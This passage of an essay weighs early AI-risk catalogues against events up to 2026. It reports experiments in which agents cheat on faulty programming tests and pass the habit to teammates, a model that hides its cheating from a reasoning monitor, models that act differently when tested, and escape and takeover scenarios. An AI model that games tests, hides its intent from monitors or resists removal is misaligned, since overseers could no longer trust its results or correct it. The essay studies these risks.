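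In the abstract of his 2018 chapter, Sotala says that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Events support a modest version of this claim, since AI has contributed to serious crimes without being superintelligent. The claim is still untested for catastrophic risk, because Sotala's threshold was ten million deaths and the theft killed nobody. By early November, others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses.

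### Phishing and bad examples

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal passwords or install malicious software. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger gave an unusually concrete example in which a program with access to someone's email could send a colleague a message like "this is the new version of my article about X", with a virus attached. They thought the program could do this without fully understanding language, because neural networks could already generate passable text.

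The prediction that AI could write such a message was correct. Language models can do it easily, in the style of a particular person and in dozens of languages. But the predicted danger was a virus that would use this skill to spread itself through many kinds of machine, perhaps until it threatened civilization. So far the known harm has come mostly from people who use AI to improve familiar frauds.

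The warning about bad training data was less original. Yampolskiy noted that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson had already picked up swearing from its data, and expected other AIs that learned from bad examples to become socially inappropriate. The next year, a chatbot that Microsoft had released on Twitter became abusive, a well-known case that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker included in their timeline.

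Later research found a more serious problem than models copying bad examples, as when a model learns to swear from text full of swearing. Vaid cites several studies in which models that had learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones. Bad examples can therefore affect behavior they never covered, which makes the damage harder to find by checking the data.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

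In the taxonomy, Yampolskiy wrote that groups of AIs might become dangerous even if each member was safe. He also imagined an AI catching a "meme virus", a harmful idea that spreads among AIs somewhat like a cult's beliefs among people. He gave each idea a sentence or less and didn't explain how either would happen. Vaid's experiments come closest to testing them.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Suppose a test wrongly requires a program to answer 5 when asked for 2 + 2. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a special rule that outputs 5 in that one case.

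In one experiment, agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

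Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results could easily have gone the other way, and they support Yampolskiy's point that testing AIs one at a time can miss a danger. They have important limits, though:

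- Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.
- Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one where he did not, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but a follow-up traced this to a single sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.
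- The habit did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.
- Every task was a programming problem, and nobody suffered any harm.

Calling the agents "safe alone" may also overstate their safety. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the share that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Part of what spreads through a group may simply be knowledge of how to cheat.

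### Models that hide what they are doing

The catalogues foresaw deception in tests, since the treacherous turn was a central idea in them. Yampolskiy wrote that an AI might pretend to be benign for years and pass every relevant test. But he placed this among the dangers of a superhuman AI that had improved itself, and Goertzel had thought that an AI of middling intelligence could not keep up such a pretense.

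Weaker versions appeared much earlier. Vaid describes research in which developers penalized a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Other researchers found that some language models could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently during tests.

This doesn't show that the models had long-term plans. A model can learn to leave incriminating words out of its reasoning because training rewards it for doing so. But the practical problem is similar, because a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Readers of the catalogues might have expected this problem only after AI had become far more capable than people.

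### Broad ability from human text

The largest omission is how AI became general. The catalogues describe narrow programs with a single skill, copies of human brains, and seed AIs that rewrite themselves, but not language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The same language model can explain a contract, correct a computer program and comfort someone after a funeral.

Turchin and Denkenberger came closest to foreseeing language models. They cited Christiano's idea of "prosaic AI", which would combine existing techniques, mainly neural networks, without a new theory of intelligence. They thought such a system might have little ability to improve itself but could still be dangerous as a weapon or a "global brain". They were right that existing techniques might be enough, and that AI could matter greatly before it could redesign itself. But they gave the idea only one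 short paragraph and did not say that the system would learn from text.

Yampolskiy feared that an AI made by emulating an "unvetted human" brain would have ordinary human vices, such as greed and envy, and much more power. Language models may have acquired some human tendencies from text, without anyone scanning a brain. Vaid suggests that agents follow what a group accepts partly because they learned from human writing, in which people do the same. The experiments fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the agents copied a method that worked.

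Barrett and Baum's tree divides brain emulation into separate steps but has no branch for learning from text. Nobody had emulated a whole human brain by December 2026. The tree also allows for AIs of novel design, so the success of language models does not contradict it.

The emphasis on self-improvement may still prove right, although the picture of a lone seed AI in a laboratory already looks wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did some of the company's research, so AI was helping to build its successors. But people still set the agents' tasks, and no program was repeatedly rewriting itself on its own. Barrett and Baum defined self-improvement broadly, as AIs creating more intelligent AIs through better hardware or software. If people's share of the research shrank to almost nothing, the process would meet that definition even if no single AI had changed its own code.

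### Computing power, the public and chatbots

In Sotala's hardware overhang scenario, cheap computing power is already available when somebody discovers how to make computers intelligent. The best language models have instead come from companies that could afford vast data centers. Hardware limited progress, and even a brilliant programmer could not have trained a leading model on an ordinary computer.

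However, running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it did. If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips and each copy needs ten to run, the same chips can then run 1,000 copies. This resembles the overhang that Sotala thought could appear after the first AI exists. Vaid's 20,111 agents did not all run at once, but they show how easy it has become to run many copies.

The catalogues also contain little about ordinary customers. Turchin and Denkenberger expected a young AI to reach the internet by escaping. Sotala hoped that researchers would start confining their systems once the systems seemed to be gaining general abilities. Instead, companies connected their most general systems to the internet and sold access to them. Sotala's gradual takeover scenario fits this outcome much better than the escape scenarios do.

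Wide use has mixed effects on the risk. Millions of users find faults that a small team would miss. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a popular model has to withdraw something that hospitals, schools and other companies may depend on.

The catalogues partly foresaw emotional reliance on chatbots. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that AI-powered entertainment might become so addictive that people would withdraw from normal life. Their examples included social networks, virtual reality and robot companions, and they called Facebook's news feed a mild early case. But they imagined entertainment that worked like a drug, combined with technology that alters the brain. Chatbots use only words, and a lonely person may value one more as a friend or adviser than as a source of pleasure.

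They expected widespread addiction to shorten lives and reduce births. Falling birth rates would be poor evidence for this, because in many countries they began to fall long before chatbots existed. A better test would be to compare how friendships and health change over time in similar people who do and do not use chatbots for company.

### The dates

The cataloguers mostly borrowed their dates from other people. These are the main ones:

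| Milestone | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, according to about 10% of surveyed researchers | As early as 2023 | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| "Robotic brains" with some command of language | As early as 2024 | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| Computers routinely pass as human in conversation | 2029 | Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, citing the futurist Ray Kurzweil |
| AGI, according to many researchers | 2035 to 2115 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, counting from 2015 |
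| Machines become the most intelligent form of life on Earth | 2045 | Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, citing Kurzweil |
| Even chance of human-level AI | 2061 | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| One AI controls the Earth | 2100 | Turchin and Denkenberger |

AI systems learned to use language earlier than expected. Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject were in wide use before 2024, and by 2026 language models could often pass as human in short written conversations. This ability appeared first on computer screens, rather than in the self-driving cars, military drones and household robots where Turchin and Denkenberger had expected it. Capable household robots took longer.

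The researchers who thought human-level AI might arrive in 2023 were too early if "human-level" means better than people at every task, but they were closer to the truth about the pace of progress than someone who expected little to happen before 2061. Some forecasters in 2026 expect AI to surpass human experts at almost everything within a few years. Others expect it to overtake most professionals around the middle of the century, which is still before 2061.

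Some of the difference comes from definitions. The survey behind the 2061 date covered all tasks, including physical ones, while many recent forecasts cover only desk work. Machines might outperform all people at desk work such as accounting years before they can do physical work such as plumbing.

The dates affect how long people think they have to prepare. Someone who read Turchin and Denkenberger in 2018 and relied on the 2061 date would have expected to have 43 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, they will have had 17, and work on safeguards that depend on slow international negotiation would have had to start much sooner.

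### Routes that remain untested

No AI had caused a catastrophe by December 2026, so the most serious routes remain untested. These include a takeover by a single AI, a war between AIs, attacks by desperate prototypes, astronomical suffering, and the collapse of a world dependent on an AI that stops working. A permanent loss of control through many small steps is also untested, because people can still reverse most of those steps.

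The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against these routes, since most of them require AIs more capable or more widely trusted than those of 2026. Bales (2025) notes that most people doubt current AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but argues that catastrophic harm becomes more likely as AI grows more sophisticated and widespread. Someone who holds this view would not have expected a catastrophe in the last few years.

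Four years without a catastrophe do little to show which of two low estimates of the risk is right. Suppose one person thinks that AI at its present level has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Four years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 96% on the first view and about 99.6% on the second, so an observer who began by thinking both views equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 49%. But if someone had put the annual chance at 20%, four such years would have had a probability of only 41%, and the same observer should have become much more doubtful of that view.

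Survival alone also can't show that the risk of human extinction was small, because anyone who looks back at the record must have survived, whatever the risk was.

The predictions that came true don't confirm the untested routes. Yampolskiy was right that criminals would try to take over AI systems, but that is little evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity. Events short of catastrophe can be more informative if they involve a step that a catastrophe would need. For example, if an AI copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to remove it, that would be evidence about the escape route even if the AI did no damage. If AIs far more capable than people worked for decades with real authority and never tried to keep that authority, that would be evidence against a treacherous turn.
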